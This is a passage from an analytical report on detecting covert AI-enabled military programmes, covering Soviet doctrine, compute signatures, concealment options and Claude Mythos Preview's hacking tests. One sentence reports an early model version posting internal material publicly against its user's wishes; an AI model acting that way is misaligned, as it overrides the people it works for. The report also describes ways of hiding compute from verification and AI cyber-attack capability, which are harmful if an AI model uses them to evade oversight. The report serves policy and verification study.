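| May 1984 | Ogarkov makes his argument in the Soviet press |
| Early 1991 | American forces use two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, and 32 ATACMS missiles in the Gulf War |
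| July 1992 | Krepinevich completes his assessment |
| 1997 | Planned date for JSTARS to enter regular service |

The Soviet warning came about 13 years before the Gulf War, and few warnings in the history of military technology have come so early.

### How good was the warning?

The Gulf War seemed to prove the Soviet theorists right. JSTARS crews spotted a column of 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the town of Khafji, and aircraft attacked and stopped it. Ogarkov was impressed by how well the coalition coordinated its strikes throughout the depth of the theatre. Krepinevich thought the reconnaissance-strike complex might have first appeared there.

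He also thought the war had shown only a fraction of what the systems could do. The Americans had needed nearly six months in the region to connect them, struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles and often could not tell whether a strike had worked. Iraq had made little use of simple countermeasures. Less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft released were guided, and the open desert suited airborne radar much better than the towns and forests of Germany. The war supports the Soviet view of where conventional warfare was going, but it does not show that the system could have stopped a Soviet attack on NATO in 1982.

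On that point the Soviets probably did overrate the Americans. According to American sources that Adamsky cites, Soviet analysts who studied the early tests gave the US military far more credit than it deserved. Their method encouraged the mistake. A working group that Marshall co-chaired in 1988 noticed that Soviet writers paid little attention to the feasibility, cost and timing of particular inventions. Instead, these writers assumed that whole families of technology would eventually arrive and asked what would follow. This method is good for seeing that a group of inventions belongs together, but a warning analyst can't use it to estimate when they will arrive.

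The same writers also expected much from lasers and particle beams, which did not transform warfare in the following decades. A fair assessment of the theory has to include those predictions as well as the ones about precision weapons.

### Why early recognition produced no adequate counter

The Soviet Union understood the danger and had years to respond, but it never fielded reconnaissance-strike complexes in large numbers. Adamsky blames politics and the economy. Ogarkov was on bad terms with the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, because he had opposed the invasion of Afghanistan and quarrelled with Ustinov over procurement. His reform proposals won little support from other leaders. In September 1984, four months after the *Krasnaya Zvezda* article, the leadership removed him as chief of the General Staff and sent him to a command in Poland. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power the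 next year, the large increase in military spending that the General Staff wanted became politically unthinkable.

Money alone might not have been enough to build the complexes, because they needed computers and microelectronics that Soviet industry could not make in sufficient quantity or quality, and espionage could not make up the shortfall. Ogarkov admitted in the mid-1980s that the Soviet Union had too few of the new weapons to begin a new stage in the development of its forces. In Afghanistan, the Soviet army managed to link reconnaissance, command and firepower in only a few local operations.

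The manoeuvre groups are harder to judge because no war tested them. They needed training more than electronics, and they could have made a strike on the second echelon much less useful. Nobody knows whether they were an adequate counter to the system NATO actually had, as opposed to the one Soviet analysts expected. By 1991 the question no longer mattered much, because the Warsaw Pact had collapsed.

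### Which of the Soviet clues would AI provide?

Of the clues the Soviet Union used, military writing has the closest counterpart in the case of AI. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese officers have discussed for years how AI might change command and combat. Foreign analysts can study these discussions as Soviet officers studied AirLand Battle. They can also learn from exercises, because troops who will depend on AI for targeting have to practise with it.

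Budgets and public testimony are a much weaker source when the rival is secretive. American officials explained their programmes to Congress every year, so a Soviet analyst who read the hearings carefully could have learned that Assault Breaker was promising and that the services had little enthusiasm for it. China holds no comparable hearings, so an analyst might discover a Chinese AI project without learning that its intended users do not want it.

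Technical demonstrations may be harder still to observe. Assault Breaker needed aircraft, missiles, a desert range and rows of tanks, whereas engineers can test targeting software indoors on recorded radar data. Commanders will still want live tests before they trust the software, but these could look like ordinary exercises with familiar equipment. A rival could also stage demonstrations to frighten its opponents, much as Marshall's office hoped to exploit Soviet fears.

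A Soviet engineer with a stolen American chip still needed a factory to make thousands more, but a government that stole an AI model's weights could copy them without one. It could therefore acquire a capability without doing much of the research that foreign analysts would expect to see first.

The Soviet theory would still help analysts recognise AI used for targeting. A military that uses AI to find targets sooner and assign weapons to them is building a faster reconnaissance-strike complex, and analysts already know to look for links between its sensors, headquarters and launchers. They have less guidance on cyber operations or AI-accelerated weapons research, where no equivalent of deep-operations theory explains what a new tool would be for. The interval may also be shorter next time, because most of the 13 years went into building and connecting aircraft, missiles and radars. A rival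 that already has these could improve the software that runs them much sooner.

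## The physical traces of a large AI programme

Even a rival that needs only better software has to train and run it somewhere. For the most advanced AI, this takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A programme of this size leaves several *signatures*, or traces that outsiders can detect.

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI's inputs mostly from public sources, projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that xAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million in 2026.

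### Chips and chipmaking

Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and that three firms make the fast memory. It judges that nobody could build a covert factory for frontier AI chips today. A state that wants its own supply has to buy equipment and build a very large plant years before it has the chips. Trade records and satellite images can reveal the purchases and the construction. But such a plant, like a data centre, would also serve civilian customers.

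Buying chips gives much less notice. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-centre estimates, assumes that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. Company accounts and sales records identify most buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

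Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch calculated it by averaging the results of two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in court cases and the press, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales. Reporters can find the dealers because selling restricted chips is legal inside China.

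Court cases provide good detail but arrive late. In March 2026 American prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The shipments that the indictment most clearly places in China date from April and May 2025, almost a year before the announcement.

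Unlike the large totals, procurement records can identify who is using the chips. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. A frontier programme would need far more chips, but this is a rare case of a public record connecting the hardware to institutions that work with the military.

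### Construction, power and cooling

Data-centre construction is the easiest trace to see and usually gives the longest notice. Among the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. In images with a resolution of 50 centimetres, an analyst can also pick out generators, electrical substations and the main halls, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

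The same features look different from place to place. American substations usually stand in the open, but those in China are often inside buildings. FAS compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis with company announcements, and found that the announcements did not always match what the images showed.

A working data centre draws a high, steady load that shows clearly in electricity records, but outsiders need the utility's cooperation, or a spy, to get them. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than ten gigawatts. Heat is easier to observe from outside the country. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises satellite images that show when a site starts operating, sometimes weeks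 before the owner announces it, though this is the vendor's own claim.

### From cooling fans to compute

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can run. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a cooling unit's type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove.

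An image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit independently lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Some of this capacity removes heat from lights and power supplies, so Epoch divides by an overhead to get the power available to the computing equipment:

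IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch normally assumes that a Google site's total power is at most 1.2 times its IT power. The cooling capacity should fall between the IT power and the total power, so this building's IT power should be between 175 and 210 MW.

The next step is to estimate the chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the servers and the network. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips a building contains, so it infers them from what the company owned when the building opened. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100 equivalents.

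Epoch AI says that 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Omaha, that range is about 170 to 330 MW. Epoch tuned its model partly on the cases it used to measure the error, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar designs. Epoch once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. British rocket specialists made a similar error when they assumed that the V-2 burned solid fuel.

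Permits help analysts catch such mistakes. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list the planned buildings and the number and capacity of the generators. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. There would be no published permits for a secret military site, so analysts would have to rely much more on the images.

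By 6 November 2026, Epoch's database covered an estimated 45% of the world's working AI compute (90% interval: 30% to 78%), up from about 15% a year earlier. Most of its sites are American. Epoch may miss obscure sites, especially those under 100 MW. Its cooling model also does not work on standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

### Why capacity does not reveal the user

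Epoch lists the user of the Omaha site as Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but marks this "speculative". AI companies rent much of their compute, and the contracts are often secret. The same hall could run a chatbot one week and train a hacking tool the next, and a satellite would detect no change. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that it would be difficult to tell from power consumption what a well-resourced state was doing with its chips.

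A data centre's users may also be in another country. Epoch AI notes that American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, subject to some screening. An analyst who counts only the compute in China could therefore underestimate how much Chinese developers can use.

### Money and specialist staff

At the cost per H100e implied by Epoch's $9 billion estimate for the Omaha site, 100,000 H100e would cost about $4.5 billion. Listed companies report spending on this scale to their shareholders, and local governments publish some of the tax agreements, often before construction is complete. A government can pay for a project of this size from a secret budget, but the largest possible programme would be harder to fund that way. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a hypothetical American national project with around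 27 million H100e, and estimates the cost of new hardware at about $230 billion a year.

State funding is poor evidence of a weapons project, because governments also pay for civilian AI. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes China's whole AI build-out as a state-directed campaign with an official target for 2025. Financial intelligence is more useful for following a particular suspect, such as a front company that suddenly rents chips or hires engineers.

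Tracking researchers can reveal a project's purpose as well as its existence, possibly before construction begins. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. An intelligence service could watch for those who change jobs or stop publishing, much as Peierls checked German lecture lists. But commercial laboratories also keep their research secret, so a scientist who stops publishing may simply have joined a company. Tracking researchers will also reveal less if AI systems take over more of the research.

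Scher puts whistleblowers first on his list of ways to find covert projects. He suggests offering rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and asylum for the whistleblower's family. CNAS (2025) proposed a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling and a joint team of intelligence and export-control analysts. But staff at a company with a small military contract may not know the contract exists, and so could not report it.

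### The chance of finding a covert project

Most public work on the physical traces of a large AI programme comes from people who want to verify a future treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets the goal of detecting a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, which is close to what warning of a breakout requires. But treaty inspectors would have powers that intelligence analysts lack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using infrared images, suppliers' documents and social media posts, but says images and open sources would probably work best when inspectors can then visit suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

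Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection changes with size:

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings with so small a footprint |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

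Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is hiding them. This relies on one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising a data centre in a picture, because the classifier would mistake some factories for data centres. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out an undetected cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They estimate that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, because about that many would probably remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records.

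The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of an agreement to slow AI down. It has estimated how much AI compute China could divert in that scenario without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the estimate as 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, an 80% interval. The estimate assumes that China starts one year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the same shares would have come to between 22,000 and 310,000. The group says that its members had different intuitions about the estimate and that it remains very uncertain. Unambiguous evidence is also a high standard of proof, and a warning analyst would want to raise the matter on weaker evidence.

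Epoch's smuggling study assumed that journalists and investigators notice between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25%. It based these rates partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. They are informed guesses, and they apply to smuggled chips rather than whole AI projects.

Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination. If three independent methods each had a 25% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Real methods are less independent, so the combined chance would be lower. For example, a government that can silence local newspapers can probably also withhold permits and frighten employees.

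### Underground, inside a factory or across many sites

A state could put the computers underground, but it would still have to remove their heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 150 MW (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Removing that much heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.6 cubic metres a second. A large river could supply this to a cluster in a nearby tunnel, without a field of chillers on the surface. Analysts would then have to notice the excavation, power lines or water pipes, all of which a mine or hydroelectric scheme might also need.

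Hiding the computers at a heavy industrial site would be simpler. A large aluminium smelter already has a substation and a steady load of several hundred megawatts. The computers would either take power from the smelter, which would then ship less metal, or increase the site's total electricity use. An analyst with good trade or power data might notice either change, but one with only satellite images could easily miss both, particularly if the new cooling equipment resembled the old.

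Teague and colleagues consider both methods more likely than putting the computers under the sea, mainly because undersea computers would be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Nobody could reach a sealed capsule on the seabed to replace a cable. The shipyards and cable-laying ships would also attract attention during construction.

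Spreading the computers over many sites is the hardest form of concealment to detect from above. A hundred sites of 1,000 H100e would each look like a hospital or a supermarket. Training one model across them is slower because the sites have to keep exchanging data, but Scher and Thiergart think that sites of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Running a finished model across many sites is easier than training one, since separate copies need to exchange little data. However, more sites require more deliveries and technicians, and more people could disclose the programme.

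A state using any of these disguises would still need to obtain the chips. One with its own chip factories or a good smuggling network could plausibly hide tens of thousands of H100e, and perhaps 100,000. Hiding as many as Colossus 2 was due to have would be much harder. It might also be unnecessary, because a government could give its military a share of a publicly known commercial data centre.

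### Less compute for the same capability

Physical traces can show that a rival has enough compute for an advanced programme, and sometimes that it does not, but they cannot show that the programme exists or has succeeded. Their value falls as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100e with 395 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028. Each H100e would then need about 0.44 kW, down from 1.19 kW. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 44 MW instead of 119 MW, putting it below the size at which FAS and Epoch expect to find sites reliably.

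Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed, and much of the work on them leaves almost no physical trace. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less than the equivalent of 8 H100 GPUs. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes far more compute, so a frontier programme should remain easier to detect than the research that leads to it.

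## Why military progress in software is hard to see

A developer that finds a better way to train models can use it on the chips it already has. The building, the cooling fans and the electricity bill stay the same, so an analyst's estimate of the site's compute remains correct while the models improve. A developer's effective capacity can be written as *C* × *A*, where *C* is its physical compute and *A* is how much capability its methods get from each unit. Images and permits help analysts estimate only *C*. Epoch AI puts Google's Omaha site at about 170 to 330 MW. If Google's researchers doubled *A*, the effect would be about as large as going from the bottom of that range to the top, but it would not appear in satellite images.

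In April 2026, Anthropic described an advance that was partly in software. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes the company's own index of progress across hundreds of tests. The index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times faster in the run-up to the new model than before, depending on where the comparison starts. The estimate is imprecise because few tests are hard enough for the model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to discoveries by its human researchers, though the model was also larger than its predecessors, so extra compute probably contributed. The company withholds the details of those discoveries as sensitive, and even the rough figure is public only because the company chose to publish it.

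Developers can also keep a model for internal use, for weeks or indefinitely. A government agency that ran a model only for its own hackers would probably add a modest load to an already busy data centre.

Copying weights leaves even less to observe. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The thief needs computers to run the model, but can skip the research and training that might have alerted foreign analysts.

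Weapons already in service can also improve without any visible change. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area never fired, because a rounding error in its software made it search for the missile in the wrong place. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored one tenth as a slightly wrong binary number. After the computer had run continuously for about 100 hours, its clock was off by a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than 500 metres. The corrected software arrived the next day, and the battery looked the same from outside before and after the update. However, an update cannot give a missile more fuel or a radar more range, so it can improve a weapon only if the old software left some of the hardware's capability unused.

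Finally, a state can use a civilian model for military or intelligence work without changing it. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in a campaign to infiltrate roughly 30 organisations, including government agencies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Anthropic could detect the campaign because the group was using its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have had any activity to examine.

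### Vaynman and Volpe's two questions

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, offer a way to compare AI with older dual-use technologies in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Drawing on their earlier comparison of the major weapon technologies of the past 150 years, they ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use (*distinguishability*) and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy (*integration*).

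How easily military technology can be told apart from civilian technology depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly someone could convert it from one use to the other. This can change over time. In 1962 American intelligence had trouble separating the Soviet space programme from the Soviet missile force, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could do so easily, because the Soviets had been putting missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads.

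The more a technology is integrated into a country's economy and military, the more an inspector would see besides the technology itself. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a uranium enrichment plant is meant to supply a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and stands apart from the rest of the economy, and states have accepted inspections partly because a visit to a reactor reveals little about their other forces. Satellites were a harder case because they became both difficult to tell apart and widely used during the 1970s. Repeated Soviet-American talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

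A model that finds flaws for a software company can also find them for an intelligence agency. To tell military from civilian use, inspectors would need access to code and training data, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect AI to push other weapons towards it. For example, an autonomous warship needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a cargo vessel.

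They also write that armed forces could convert civilian AI systems in hours instead of months. That may be realistic for retraining a program, but most of what a breakout requires would take much longer. For example, someone would still have to obtain missile launchers for the cargo vessel and install them.

Distinguishability and integration matter differently to a warning analyst, who usually cannot inspect anything. Low distinguishability means most observations of AI work have little diagnostic value, because a purely commercial programme would produce them too. This also complicates proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. High integration means every large economy will have the technology, so possession alone is not suspicious.

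A model becomes easier to recognise as military when it gets closer to a fielded force, as engineers install it on a closed network, connect it to radar tracks and train a unit to use it. War on the Rocks, which applies the same framework, treats frontier compute as an awkward intermediate case, because a training cluster of thousands of chips is at least a physical object. That is more useful for limiting training than for finding out what a finished model is doing.

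Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable by using separate hardware or technical markers. Such an agreement might reduce everyday suspicion, but a state preparing a breakout would have a strong incentive to leave the markers off, so other states could not take their absence as reassurance.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Mythos Preview is a rare case in which outsiders can date a jump in hacking ability. Anthropic saw signs in early training results that the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour safety review before allowing widespread internal use.

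| Date in 2026 | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic makes an early version available to its staff | Nothing was announced |
| 26 March | Fortune reports on drafts found in an open data store | The model exists, and its developer claims a large lead in hacking |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and offers it to selected organisations | The company's own test results |
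| 13 May | The UK's AI Security Institute reports on a newer version | It can complete both of the institute's simulated attacks |
| 11 June | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence | The model is about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks |

Anthropic first disclosed the model by accident. Its publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and anyone could search close to 3,000 unpublished files. Nolan reports that one draft described the model's training as complete. Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with early customers.

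The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the first detailed independent results. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, like the one Kimi K3 later faced. It estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial control systems. Neither network had active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms, so the results do not show that it could break into a defended military system.

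The newer version did better, finishing the company network in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, according to the institute's post as quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners had received this version on 7 April. For five weeks, the institute's published results were for a weaker model than the one in use. Epoch also found that some people who considered Mythos Preview no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at tests of the earlier version. An analyst can make the same mistake if a rival changes a system's weights without changing its name.

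Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated a lead of seven months over the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase may partly reflect how hard people were looking. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, received five reports from the model, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms.

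### What a foreign observer could have known

A careful observer could have seen in February 2026 that AI was getting better at hacking. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. In the same week, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which could find unknown flaws in software that companies were using. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the AI Security Institute had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February.

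None of this would have revealed that a much stronger model was already in use, and some evidence suggested otherwise. In work with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, Opus 4.6 had turned flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic also brought a rewritten safety policy into force on 24 February. The timing may have been unrelated to what else happened that day, even if it looks like a signal in hindsight.

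Watching for a dedicated hacking programme would not have helped either, because there was no separate team, budget or data set for a foreign service to find. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. Its hacking skill came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently.

An intelligence service's best opportunities came from carelessness and human sources. A service that routinely searched Anthropic's public web addresses could have found the drafts before Fortune did, though nobody has published when they became accessible. It could also have recruited someone at a company testing the model early. Either method would have yielded Anthropic's own claims, and independent measurements were not available until after the announcement.

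Vaynman and Volpe assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and want publicity. Mythos Preview partly supports this assumption. The public learned of it 30 days after internal use began, and the official announcement came 12 days later. But Anthropic wanted software companies to know about the danger so that they could fix the flaws in their products. An armed force that planned to exploit those flaws would want to keep them secret.

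Six weeks is too short to build a drone fleet, but it could matter a great deal in cyber operations. At the announcement, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of testing and that 99% of them still needed fixing, but it did not say how many it had confirmed. An intelligence service with secret access could have collected such flaws and used them until they were fixed.

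Publicly known models can hide a similar gap. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a few trusted partners. A foreign laboratory that tested Fable 5 for hacking would mostly learn how well its safeguards worked. According to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch AI, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's ordinary commercial line.

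### Flyorov and the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from an absence of publications that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and the leading American specialists seemed to have stopped publishing on nuclear fission altogether. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

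He was right. American physicists had been holding back papers on fission since 1940. But Soviet spies had been passing Moscow documents about the British bomb project since 1941, so it is hard to say how much difference his letter made.

The silence was informative because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, and academic physicists had strong reasons to publish. War work on radar could explain why some of them had stopped publishing, but it could not easily explain why papers on fission in particular had almost disappeared. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 90% chance of this happening if there was a secret bomb project and a 10% chance if there was not. The silence would then be nine times as likely with a project as without one.

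AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their best methods secret, so their silence is weak evidence of military work. If a company with a secret military project had a 95% chance of withholding its best methods, and a company without one had an 80% chance, silence would be only about 1.2 times as likely with the project. Anthropic, for example, has refused to describe the advance behind Mythos Preview. A company might withhold such details to protect a trade secret, to avoid spreading a dangerous technique or to hide military work.

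Flyorov's method should still work where people normally publish. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers release detailed papers with their models. If several of them stopped within a few weeks of each other, analysts would have reason to ask whether the government had ordered it, although a new export rule or tougher competition could have the same effect. Another possible sign is a company leaving out hacking scores after reporting them for every previous model. The closest modern equivalent to what Flyorov noticed would be a university group that publishes regularly on AI for undersea sensing and then stops, especially if its members have not left for industry.

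### Ranking the clues that remain

Nobody has a set of known secret AI programmes on which to test these clues, so their order is a matter of judgement.

Leaks are most diagnostic when they contain specific, checkable details. The Mythos draft named the model and described its abilities, which would have been hard to explain if no such model existed. Leaks are also fairly common. Days later, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Models can cause leaks too. An early version of Mythos Preview posted internal technical material on a public website against the wishes of the employee using it.

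A leaked document can be authentic and still contain exaggerations. The Mythos draft was written for a product launch, and a rival could plant something similar. Well-placed insiders can also be wrong. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company checked, each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. A spy who accurately reported the early claims would have misled his government. An armed force would also leave fewer drafts where strangers could find them, because it has no product to launch.

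**Changed behaviour in exercises** comes next, because it bears directly on fielded capability. If a headquarters assigns hundreds of targets in minutes with a much smaller staff, across several exercises with unplanned changes, ordinary explanations become less plausible. A single impressive exercise is much weaker evidence, since officers can script it. Analysts would also see this change late, when units already have the system.

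Unexplained cyber operations are hard to interpret as signs of AI progress, because skilled people with enough time can do most of what a model does, and victims often cannot tell who attacked them. A sudden run of intrusions through previously unknown flaws in many unrelated products would be stronger evidence, since human teams tend to specialise, but the attacker might still have bought the exploits or stockpiled them over years.

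Procurement notices are good evidence of who wants AI and for what purpose. A notice for a model that will run on a particular command's closed network is a strong sign of military interest. But armed forces everywhere are buying AI, and much of what they buy disappoints them, so a notice is weak evidence that they have achieved a sudden advance. Notices are still useful because they may appear long before a unit can use the system.

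**Staff movements** are the least useful of the five, because AI researchers change employers often and a move to a weapons project would usually look like a move to a start-up. They would rank higher if the people moving had no obvious commercial reason to work together, for example if specialists in sonar, submarine tracking and machine learning all left their posts for the same unnamed institute.

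## A staged indicator list, from research to fielded force

A leak or an odd staff movement is more useful to analysts who have already written down what should come before and after it. No indicator list for an AI-driven breakout appears to be public, but researchers have adapted indications and warning to the related problems of cyber attacks and loss of human control over AI.

### Warning of cyber attacks

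Hackers, like armies, have to prepare. They choose a target, look for weaknesses in its software and acquire the tools to exploit them, as Goyal, Hossain and colleagues describe in *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018). Defenders usually notice only the later phases of an attack, according to *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The IARPA programme it describes aimed to forecast attacks hours to weeks earlier than existing methods could.

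INSA (2018), an American association for intelligence professionals and contractors, proposed a method close to Grabo's. A company picks the attack it most expects, breaks it into indicators and monitors them continuously. Lilly, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents*, worked through a real case, the phishing emails the Russian group APT29 sent to American agencies, think tanks and businesses in November 2018. The campaign was already over when they chose it, so their exercise has the same weakness as Grabo's scoring of Czechoslovakia.

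A forward test needs warnings that someone can compare with later attacks. In *DARKMENTION*, Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues (2018) published a forward test of a system they had built under the IARPA programme. The system collected posts from more than 400 hacker forums and markets and picked out mentions of known software flaws. It then compared these mentions with over 500 past attacks on two companies, a defence contractor and a financial firm, to derive rules. A rule might be that the contractor has a 40–50% chance of receiving a malicious email exactly three days after hackers on certain forums mention the Debian operating system.

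The system tests each rule for diagnostic value, a check Grabo would have recognised. It divides the number of times an attack followed the forum activity by the number of times the activity occurred, and keeps the rule only if the low end of that estimate is higher than the chance of such an attack on a random day.

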